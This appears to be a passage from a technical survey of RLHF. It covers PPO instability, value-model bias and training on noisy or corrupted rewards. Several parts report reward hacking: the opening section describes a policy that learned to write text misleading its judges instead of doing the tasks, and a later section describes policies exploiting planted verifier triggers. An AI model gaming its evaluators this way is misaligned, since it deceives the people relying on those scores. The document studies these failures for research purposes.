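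Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing the tasks, even though the reasoning judges had succeeded by the usual standard. The policy had instead learned to write text that misled the judge about the answer's quality, and did so in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers added instructions meant to counter such text. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, ranking above Gemini 2.5.

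The gold reward had failed along with the proxy. The reasoning judges worked well by the gold standard only if they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and they may have picked up its weaknesses too. A policy that learned to exploit the small reasoning judge could also exploit the large gold judge. The judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, so the gold judge could detect policies that exploited them.

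*R-Align* also carries this risk because it trains judges to give the reasons that Gemini 3 Pro would give, so a judge could gain fidelity by acquiring that model's blind spots. The improved results in mathematics and coding suggest that the judges learned more than those blind spots, since an answer key doesn't share them.

### What a judge's reasons add to its verdicts

The reasons a judge gives for its verdict on a pair suggest which features it rewards, and therefore what a policy might learn to exaggerate. The verdict alone shows only which answer won. Developers choosing between two judges of similar accuracy would benefit from comparing the judges' reasons with human comments on a sample of pairs. In the *R-Align* experiment, this comparison would have favoured Qwen3-14B over RRM-32B before any training.

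A developer can also test a judge's stated reason. If the judge cites the bulleted list as its reason for choosing the comforting answer, the developer can turn the list into ordinary sentences and run the judge again. If the judge now chooses the clinical answer, the list mattered. If the verdict stays the same, the list was not essential, even though the judge cited it.

In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the gold judge wrote plausible explanations for its high scores, so reading them would not have been enough to reveal the problem. The researchers discovered it by reading the policy's answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues automated some of this reading with an agent that compares a policy's answers from different points in training, without access to the clean reward. The agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred and usually placed the start of the hacking close to the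 reference step. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six. The comparison doesn't include runs without hacking, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

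## PPO runs that succeed or collapse with their settings

Even when the reward is correct, a policy can fail because the training algorithm does. PPO is especially vulnerable to this because it has more settings than RLOO or GRPO and depends on its value model. Settings that work with one reward model may ruin a run with another.

### How PPO updates a policy

PPO treats each token of an answer as a separate decision. In each round, the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm makes one or more updates to the policy's parameters $\theta$. For every token $y_t$ it tracks the probability ratio

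$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The ratio starts each round at 1, and a value of 1.2 means that the token has become 20% more likely. PPO maximises the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token starts with a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective grows until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so it stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops pushing the probability down at 0.08. Because the objective takes the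 minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it can still correct an update that accidentally raised a token with a negative advantage to 0.15.

Clipping limits each round but not the whole run. Ten rounds that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it by 6.2. The KL penalty is what ties the policy to its starting point, and PPO usually subtracts it token by token:

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

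Only the last token receives the reward model's score. The value model has to spread this information over the answer. From the text so far, $s_t$, it predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, and the algorithm measures how much each token changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The second formula is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), with the discount factor set to 1, as is usual for language models. An example is an answer of four tokens with a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty.

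| Token | Prediction before it | Change $\delta_t$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$, so the second token gets −0.3 because the prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, that token gets +0.5, the final reward minus the prediction before it. A low $\lambda$ gives less noisy advantages but makes them depend heavily on the value model's predictions. The value model learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and a target built from the rewards.

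### Two ways for a run to collapse

In 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters using a basic version of PPO, and described the results in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. The reward rose and the training losses settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, which the researchers call pattern collapse. The other signs of collapse were longer answers, a rising KL divergence, and falling perplexity, meaning the policy had become more certain of each next token.

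The researchers then tried common remedies. A per-token KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ did most to keep long runs stable. Normalising the rewards and cutting off extreme values helped for a while, but the same warning signs were growing and would probably have led to collapse in a longer run. A bonus for unpredictable answers worked in some runs, but changing one of its thresholds by 10% made training fail. Some remedies interfered with each other, such as normalising advantages and clipping the value model's loss.

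The final recipe, PPO-max, combines normalised and clipped rewards, the KL penalty and a value model trained in advance, among other measures. Training with it ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On harmful English prompts, annotators preferred the trained policy in 62% of comparisons and the model it started from in 5%. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran into a different failure while training a 3-billion-parameter model for *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Their policy would suddenly refuse to answer or break off mid-sentence, and the reward dropped. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ allows a higher reward, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 did raise the reward. Below 0.05, policies collapsed before reaching the higher reward and ended up worse than with 0.05. This result held across more than 20 runs.

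The value model's error rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. Raising, lowering or gradually changing its learning rate made little difference. Lin and colleagues therefore saved the policy at every iteration. After a collapse, they went back three iterations and restarted with a new value model, leaving the policy unchanged for one iteration so that the value model could catch up. Training tended to collapse again within 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first.

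Exploiting the reward model can't explain this failure, because the proxy reward fell. The value model's error is a plausible cause, but it may also have been a result of the failure. If a policy suddenly starts writing broken sentences, predictions based on its earlier answers will be wrong whatever caused the change.

A third set of runs shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries with models of three sizes, using a single untuned learning rate and four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones almost 80% of the time. But two runs with 1 billion parameters reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole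 sentences together without spaces.

With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty reduced these two policies' rewards by about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but their total reward was still higher, so the runs had succeeded by the measure that PPO maximises. The smallest reward models were probably a large part of the problem, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. But the policy was smaller too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect.

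### Settings at either extreme

*OpenRLHF* (2024), by Hu, Wu and colleagues, describes an open-source library for such runs and gives another full set of values. The ranges in the table cover this library and the three projects above, including values tried in searches for stable settings. Most of the effects follow from the equations.

| Setting | Values | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | The reward hardly rises in the time available | The policy changes faster than the value model can follow |
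| Value-model learning rate | $1.65\times10^{-6}$ to $9\times10^{-6}$ | Predictions lag behind the policy | Predictions swing with every batch |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.01 to 0.3 | The policy exploits the reward model or collapses | The policy stays close to its starting point |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | Each batch teaches little | Updates go further than the batch can justify |
| Reward scale | Varies | The KL penalty outweighs the reward | The KL penalty hardly counts |
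| Batch size | 128 to 2,048 | Updates are noisy | There are fewer updates for the same number of answers |
| Passes over each batch | 1 to 4 | Training needs more new answers | The policy learns from outdated answers |
| $\lambda$ | 0.9 to 0.95 | Advantages take on the value model's errors | Advantages are noisy |

Measured thresholds don't carry over well from one project to another. Lin and colleagues found training unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048 answers and settled on 512, yet Zheng and colleagues used 128 throughout. Hu and colleagues gave the value model a learning rate 18 times the policy's, while Huang and colleagues used the same rate for both. The clip range seems to matter less than its place in the algorithm suggests. Zheng and colleagues found that changing it had little effect, and no value they tried steadied training as well as the KL penalty did.

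Details that look minor can also make a run fail. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, changes a token's probability each time the policy computes it. The ratio $\rho_t$ is then no longer 1 at the start of a round, so Huang and colleagues turned dropout off. They also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that reached the length limit before its end marker, because the reward model had learned to score only complete summaries.

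Whether the −1 for an unfinished summary acts as a penalty depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues first shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. If the typical score had been −3, an unfinished summary would have scored two points higher than a typical finished one, and the policy would have learned never to stop. Adding a constant to every score is usually harmless, but here it could reverse what the policy learns.

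### A value model that underrates unfinished answers

Developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, since both turn text into a number. But a reward model learns only from complete answers. Huang and colleagues' reward models gave nearly every unfinished summary a negative score. In one example, the score was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. So at the start of PPO training, a copied value model predicts a poor result until the answer is almost complete.

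In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A program scored each final answer +1 or −1, so there was no learned reward model whose mistakes could mislead the policy. Ordinary PPO still failed, because the policy's answers got shorter as soon as training began and its accuracy fell with their length.

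The researchers measured the advantages at each position and found them largest for early tokens, which they blame for the shorter answers. A simplified example shows how the bias can arise. Suppose an answer would earn 0.6 whether the policy stops halfway or writes all 50 tokens, and the value model's prediction rises steadily from −4.4 at the start to 0.6 at the end. The prediction halfway through is −1.9, so stopping there has an advantage of $0.6-(-1.9)=2.5$. Continuing leads to the same reward through 25 increases of 0.1, but with $\lambda=0.95$ these add up to only about 1.4, so training favours stopping.

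With $\lambda=1$, both choices have an advantage of 2.5 and the preference disappears, so the bias occurs only when a prediction is wrong and $\lambda$ is below 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their argument fully holds only for $\lambda=1$. When $\lambda$ is lower, the advantage still includes later predictions and their errors.

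A low $\lambda$ also slows the value model's learning. For a token $n$ places before the end, the final reward's direct contribution to the target is multiplied by $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda=0.95$, about 8% remains 50 tokens from the end, enough for the value model to learn from on short summaries. At 500 tokens from the end, less than one part in 100 billion remains.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and named the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They first trained the value model alone on answers from the fixed starting policy. In the main run, they used $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, under two length limits.

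| Method | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | – |
| PPO with value pretraining only | 29.4 | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |

VC-PPO is also sensitive to its settings. With $\lambda=1$ for the policy as well, it solved 29.4% instead of 41.9%, probably because the advantages were too noisy. In a separate comparison after 100 training steps, pretraining the value model for 50 steps gave 20.6%, 100 steps gave 30.1%, and 150 steps gave 25.1%. The researchers used AIME scores to choose such settings, which may make the comparison with GRPO too favorable to VC-PPO.

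Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that starting the value model as a copy of the reward model or as an ordinary language model with a new output layer led to similar results after some early fluctuation. Answer length may explain the difference from Yuan and colleagues' results. In a short chat, training can correct the value model in time, but in long mathematical work the policy may stop reasoning at length before that happens. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which would have slowed such a change, whereas Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero. Both groups recommend training the value model before the policy.

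### Dividing one score among sentences

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think a more basic cause of instability is that the whole answer gets a single score, which doesn't show which parts contributed to it. Their method, *S2T-RLHF*, rewrites each sentence in several ways and records how the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then shifts credit between the tokens of each sentence within fixed limits.

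The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO and raised the learning rate from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ as a stress test. In an example run at the higher rate, two older methods that assign credit token by token broke down, with the reward below zero for much of the run while the KL divergence kept growing. The sentence-based method avoided this.

However, ordinary PPO had some of the tightest control over KL divergence in the stress tests. The results are therefore better evidence against dividing noisy scores very finely than against using a single score. Under normal settings, the new method reduced the average early change in the PPO objective from 0.011 to 0.001 per step, but the standard deviations were 0.034 and 0.013, so the difference is uncertain.

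The gains in answer quality are clearer. With two other combinations of policy and reward model, the new method's answers beat those of ordinary PPO by 58% to 28% and by 57% to 30% in comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini. Each training step took 82% longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the score among sentences doesn't correct it. If the reward model scores a bad answer two points too high, the sentences' shares still add up to two points too many.

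### How reward errors add to the sensitivity

The effect of PPO's $\beta$ setting depends on the scale of the reward. Because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, a gap of 1 between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$. If every score doubles, the factor becomes 55. Errors are exponentiated too, so overrating an answer by half a point multiplies its odds by 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.05$.

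These factors are derived mathematically, and a real run stops well short of the best policy. But measurements confirm that reward models differ in scale even when they are trained in the same way. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, whose scores on the same validation summaries had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9. At $\beta=0.05$, gaining one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 33, 27 or 38. The same $\beta$ therefore restricts the policy less with one reward model than with another. This may also explain why Zheng and colleagues found the penalty essential at 0.05, while Anthropic, according to Zheng and colleagues, had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect from it.

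Whitening divides rewards by their standard deviation, often after subtracting their mean. This removes the difference in scale but, like GRPO's normalisation, can amplify noise. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so only 10% of the variance in the scores is signal. Whitening raises the total standard deviation from 0.32 to 1 but leaves the signal at 10% of the variance. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, this reward model orders about 60% of pairs correctly.

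If the algorithm whitens the scores before subtracting the KL penalty, the two effects multiply. At $\beta=0.05$, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds by about 560 without whitening and by about 485 million with it, even though most of that lead is error. Sampling the same answer again doesn't correct the error, because the reward model gives it the same wrong score each time.

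The strength of the KL penalty also depends on whether it is added before or after the scores are normalised. PPO-max normalises the scores first. With a standard deviation of 2, this halves the scores, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 works like 0.1 on the original scale. If the answers later become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the same setting works like 0.025. PPO-max uses running averages, which soften the change. Huang and colleagues whitened the rewards with the penalty already included, which keeps the balance between the scores and the penalty. Whitening shortened their policies' summaries and lowered the win rate, but the account of amplified errors is still a derivation that hasn't been tested, because they didn't measure how much of the reward was noise.

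The value model can worsen the effects of the reward model's errors. If a reward model overrates answers that open by praising the question, a value model initialized from it may predict a higher reward as soon as the praise appears. Those tokens then receive credit immediately, and the policy may pick up the habit sooner. This is an inference from the equations, as the experiments measured only the copied model's bias against unfinished text. Initializing the value model from a different network would probably only delay the problem, since it would still learn to predict the proxy reward, including its mistakes.

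Finally, developers often choose $\beta$, the stopping point and the best seed by looking at the proxy reward, which favours runs that exploit its errors. In the runs of Huang and colleagues, choosing by total reward would have favoured the two that wrote the worst summaries. Zheng and colleagues concluded that neither the reward nor the training loss shows whether PPO is working. A small human evaluation would catch the worst cases. About a dozen comparisons can separate a win rate of 20% from 50% by two standard errors, while separating 60% from 50% takes about 100.

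### PPO against simpler algorithms

PPO's failure in the mathematics experiment came from how the researchers had set up the value model, not from PPO's basic objective. With rewards from an answer check, PPO solved 5.6% of the problems, while GRPO, which has no value model, solved 35.8%. GRPO clips its updates in the same way as PPO, and PPO overtook it once the researchers pretrained the value model and changed $\lambda$. The lead of this modified version, VC-PPO, was narrower when each method had 32 attempts at each problem and the longer limit. VC-PPO then solved 73.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 70.0% for GRPO.

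PPO and DPO are harder to tell apart on open-ended requests. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and, separately, with DPO, then had GPT-4 compare each result with the starting model on 160 prompts. The PPO model beat the starting model 63.5% of the time and the DPO model beat it 60.1% of the time, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. PPO's answers were 12% longer. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the best PPO policy also barely beat the DPO policy.

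*R-Align* provides the clearest evidence that the reward can cause a collapse, because only the judge differed between the PPO run that kept improving and the one that collapsed. Both judges gave rewards of +1 or −1, so a difference in scale can't explain the result. Bad rewards also cause problems with simpler algorithms. Shang and colleagues saw policies collapse under RLOO with one reward model, and Wang, Hao and colleagues found that GRPO policies exploited most of the biases the researchers had planted.

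Each view is right about a different kind of failure. When the proxy reward falls along with the quality of the answers, as it did for Lin and colleagues, the value model and the settings should be examined first, and a simpler algorithm may well help. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, switching from PPO to GRPO does not remove the cause. An algorithm without a value model is also useful for comparing reward models, because the value model can then be ruled out as the reason for a poor policy.

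It also saves memory, since PPO has to hold the policy, the starting policy, the reward model and the value model. The saving in time may be smaller. When Hu and colleagues profiled PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, about 80% of the training time went to generating answers, which every algorithm that trains on fresh answers has to do.

Researchers still use both kinds of algorithm. In 2026, *R-Align* and Chen and colleagues relied on PPO, while Amazon's training recipe used GRPO.

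## Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

To separate reward errors from problems with the training algorithm, researchers can start with a reward they know to be correct, such as one based on an answer key or program tests, and corrupt a chosen fraction of the reward values. They train one policy on the clean reward and another on the corrupted reward with the same settings, then score both with the clean reward. Any difference beyond the normal variation between runs comes from the added errors.

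### What random errors do to the gradient

Suppose every answer is right or wrong, so its true reward $t$ is 1 or 0. A verifier (the program or model that checks answers) accepts a wrong answer with probability $p$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability $n$, the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns $p$ on average and a right one earns $1-n$. One formula for the observed reward $\tilde r$ covers both cases:

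$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid t]=p+(1-p-n)\,t.$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting a baseline removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by $J=1-p-n$, so the average policy gradient keeps its direction but is scaled by $J$. If the verifier flips 25% of rewards each way, $J$ is 0.5 and the gradient halves. At 50% the gradient is zero, and above 50% it points towards wrong answers.

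For example, suppose a policy answers correctly 40% of the time. With true rewards, right answers have an advantage of +0.6 and wrong ones −0.4. When 25% of rewards are flipped, right answers average a reward of 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25. The overall average is 0.45, so the advantages shrink to +0.3 and −0.2. The signal halves while the sampling noise in each update hardly changes, so estimating the update's direction equally well takes roughly four times as many answers.

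In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues analyse a simplified version of GRPO and find the same threshold. Wrong answers take over when $J$ is negative, but when it is positive they die out and noise mainly slows learning.

With a KL penalty, more training can't undo the damage from flipped rewards, because flips shrink the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers but leave the penalty unchanged. If the policy starts with equal chances of a right and a wrong answer and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy is right 88% of the time with true rewards but only 73% when 25% of rewards are flipped. GRPO shrinks the gradient further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which flips increase. With 25% flips, the gradient falls to 49% of its original size on a problem that the policy solves 40% of the time, and to 24% on one that it solves 5% of the time.

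### Flipping experiments

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained policies with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. Each program's reward was the share of three tests it passed. The researchers flipped test results with 10% probability in four ways, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. The table shows the final reward on 90 other problems, measured with the correct tests.

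| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for every program in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for every program in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The two models scored 0.487 and 0.609 before training, so they kept most of their gains in every row. Flipping a whole group at once did less harm than flipping programs or results separately, although most of these comparisons come from one or two runs.

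GRPO's normalisation can explain the difference. If all eight programs in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, and they stay at zero when every reward flips. If only one program's reward flips, that program gets an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven get +0.4. With 10% flips, 57% of all-correct groups of eight contain at least one flipped reward. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to each update. All-correct groups also become more common as the policy improves.

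With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average score over two late checkpoints stayed within one point of its result with clean rewards at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, the share of problems the policy solved on the first attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts did not change.

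In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) flipped 25% of the rewards for individual answers while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. After 200 steps, the policy's average score on four benchmarks had risen from 21.1 to 32.2 with GRPO and to 35.9 with their own method, VIMPO. Without the flipped rewards, GRPO reached 37.4 and VIMPO 39.5, but those runs trained for longer, so the noise accounts for only part of each gap.

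VIMPO estimates each token's advantage from how far the policy's probability for it has moved from the starting policy's. A separate loss uses the reward, making the sum of these movements over an answer match the answer's reward minus the group's mean. Unlike in GRPO, a flipped reward therefore doesn't directly set the advantage of every token in the answer, which may be why VIMPO's lead was larger with noise. However, Kang and colleagues did one run per setting and did not compare VIMPO with PPO.

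The review *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues that used PPO itself. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

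Results for Qwen models on MATH-500 need particular care. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The model may have seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. High tolerance in such a test is therefore partly due to the model and the task.

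### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumes that the verifier makes mistakes equally often on all wrong answers, and equally often on all right ones. If the error rates depend on the answer $y$, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid y]=p(y)+\big(1-p(y)-n(y)\big)\,t(y).$$

Now $p(y)$ differs between answers, so a baseline can't remove it and the gradient changes direction. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers, every wrong answer that begins with "Certainly", and 5% of other wrong answers.

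| Answer | Starting share | Accepted | Advantage at the start | Advantage once nearly all answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 80% | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, without "Certainly" | 59% | 5% | −0.31 | −0.75 |
| Wrong, with "Certainly" | 1% | 100% | +0.64 | +0.20 |

At the start, the verifier's false-positive rate is 6.6% and its false-negative rate is 20%, so $J$ is 0.73. By that measure it is much better than a verifier with 25% random flips. The policy improves at first because right answers are common and usually earn a reward. But wrong answers with "Certainly" always have a positive advantage, so if training continues without a KL penalty, they eventually make up most of the policy's output. By then the verifier accepts nearly every wrong answer the policy produces.

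*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting such errors in the verifier for arithmetic tasks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With "Certainly" as the trigger, that share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage. The table shows why this can happen. The advantage of wrong answers with "Certainly" would start at about +0.15 if the verifier accepted half of them, but fall to −0.30 once nearly all answers were right.

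The damage was greater when the trigger brought more extra reward and when the policy used it more often at the start. With a correct verifier at every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

The researchers caution that they specified these errors by hand, whereas a real verifier may have several weaknesses that interact. Policies also exploit weaknesses that nobody planned. In another study in the review, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

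Not every systematic error leads to this. In one experiment, incomplete tests for Python problems inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently had no easy way to produce more incorrect programs that passed the tests. Systematic false negatives can also be fairly harmless when the policy can avoid them and still answer correctly. For example, one policy learned to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected correct answers in English.

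### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make nearly all their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. A program that fails a test certainly has a bug, but one that passes may have bugs the test doesn't cover. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for answers by Qwen3-4B. On the CodeContests benchmark, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% of those that passed. When the model checked its own solutions to math problems, 96% of those it rejected were wrong, and so were 46% of those it accepted.

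Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones. It lowers a rejected answer's probability less strongly once the policy is less likely to give that answer than the starting policy was. Lowering some probabilities raises others, and if every answer in a group is wrong, nothing indicates which ones should rise. NOPO therefore multiplies each group's update by the share of its answers that the verifier accepted. A group with 4 accepted answers out of 16 gets a quarter of the full weight, and a group with none is ignored.

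The table gives the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the results for many attempts, where NOPO has a clear lead. But the GRPO policy does much better when only one attempt is allowed, even though a fifth of the programs that the tests accepted at the start were wrong. NOPO also depends on the verifier rejecting enough answers. With the self-checking model, which caught only about one in eight wrong solutions, NOPO beat GRPO by under one point for Qwen3-4B and did slightly worse than GRPO for Qwen3-8B.

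### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, we can undo the shrinkage. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, first estimate $p$ and $n$ on examples with known answers. They set aside 20% of the training set, spoil half of its correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count how often the reward model accepts the wrong solutions and rejects the right ones. During training, they replace each observed reward with

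$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-p}{1-p-n}.$$

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted ($p=0.1$) and 20% of right answers are rejected ($n=0.2$), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ for a right answer and $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$ for a wrong one. These averages equal the true rewards.

The next step is to subtract the group's mean. For Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction is then complete. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards would cancel the correction, because $\hat r$ is only a shifted and stretched copy of $\tilde r$. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the part that noise adds:

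$$Z=\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,n(1-n)+(1-\bar r)\,p(1-p)}{(1-p-n)^2}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward. The algorithm divides by $\sqrt{Z}$, replacing $Z$ with a small positive number if the estimate is negative, which can happen in small groups.

They tested the correction with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after flipping rewards at known rates. The table gives accuracy before and after the correction. With clean rewards, the two policies reached 74.3% and 65.7%.

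| $p$, $n$ | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, but Llama's largest gains are suspicious because they take it past its result with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, but with one pair of rates for all prompts, the correction in Dr. GRPO only divides every advantage by $J$. For $J=0.7$, this leads to the same best policy as lowering their KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.007. It also enlarges the gradient, but their optimiser largely cancels this. An 11-point gain from such a small adjustment may partly be variation between runs, as each figure comes from a single seed.

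They then used two learned reward models in place of the flipped rewards, counting positive scores as acceptances.

| Reward model | $p$ | $n$ | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |

AceMath has the higher $J$, so policies trained with it should have been better, but they were worse both with and without the correction. Its errors may depend on features of the answers, or its error rates on the policy's own answers may differ from those on the artificially spoiled solutions.

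Estimating the error rates takes many labelled examples. With 747 right and 747 wrong solutions, El Mansouri and colleagues' proven guarantee allows an error of about 0.11 in $J$, or 18% for AceMath and 23% for the other reward model. The estimates also go out of date as the policy's answers change. A correction that treats all wrong answers alike can't repair systematic errors. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the answer key contained mistakes that the model itself tended to make, and a related correction failed even when given the true error rates.

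### Dropping answers with unreliable scores

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used PPO with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and did not add errors to its scores. They compared the model's scores for programs with whether the programs were correct. High and low scores were fairly reliable, but programs with middling scores varied much more in quality.

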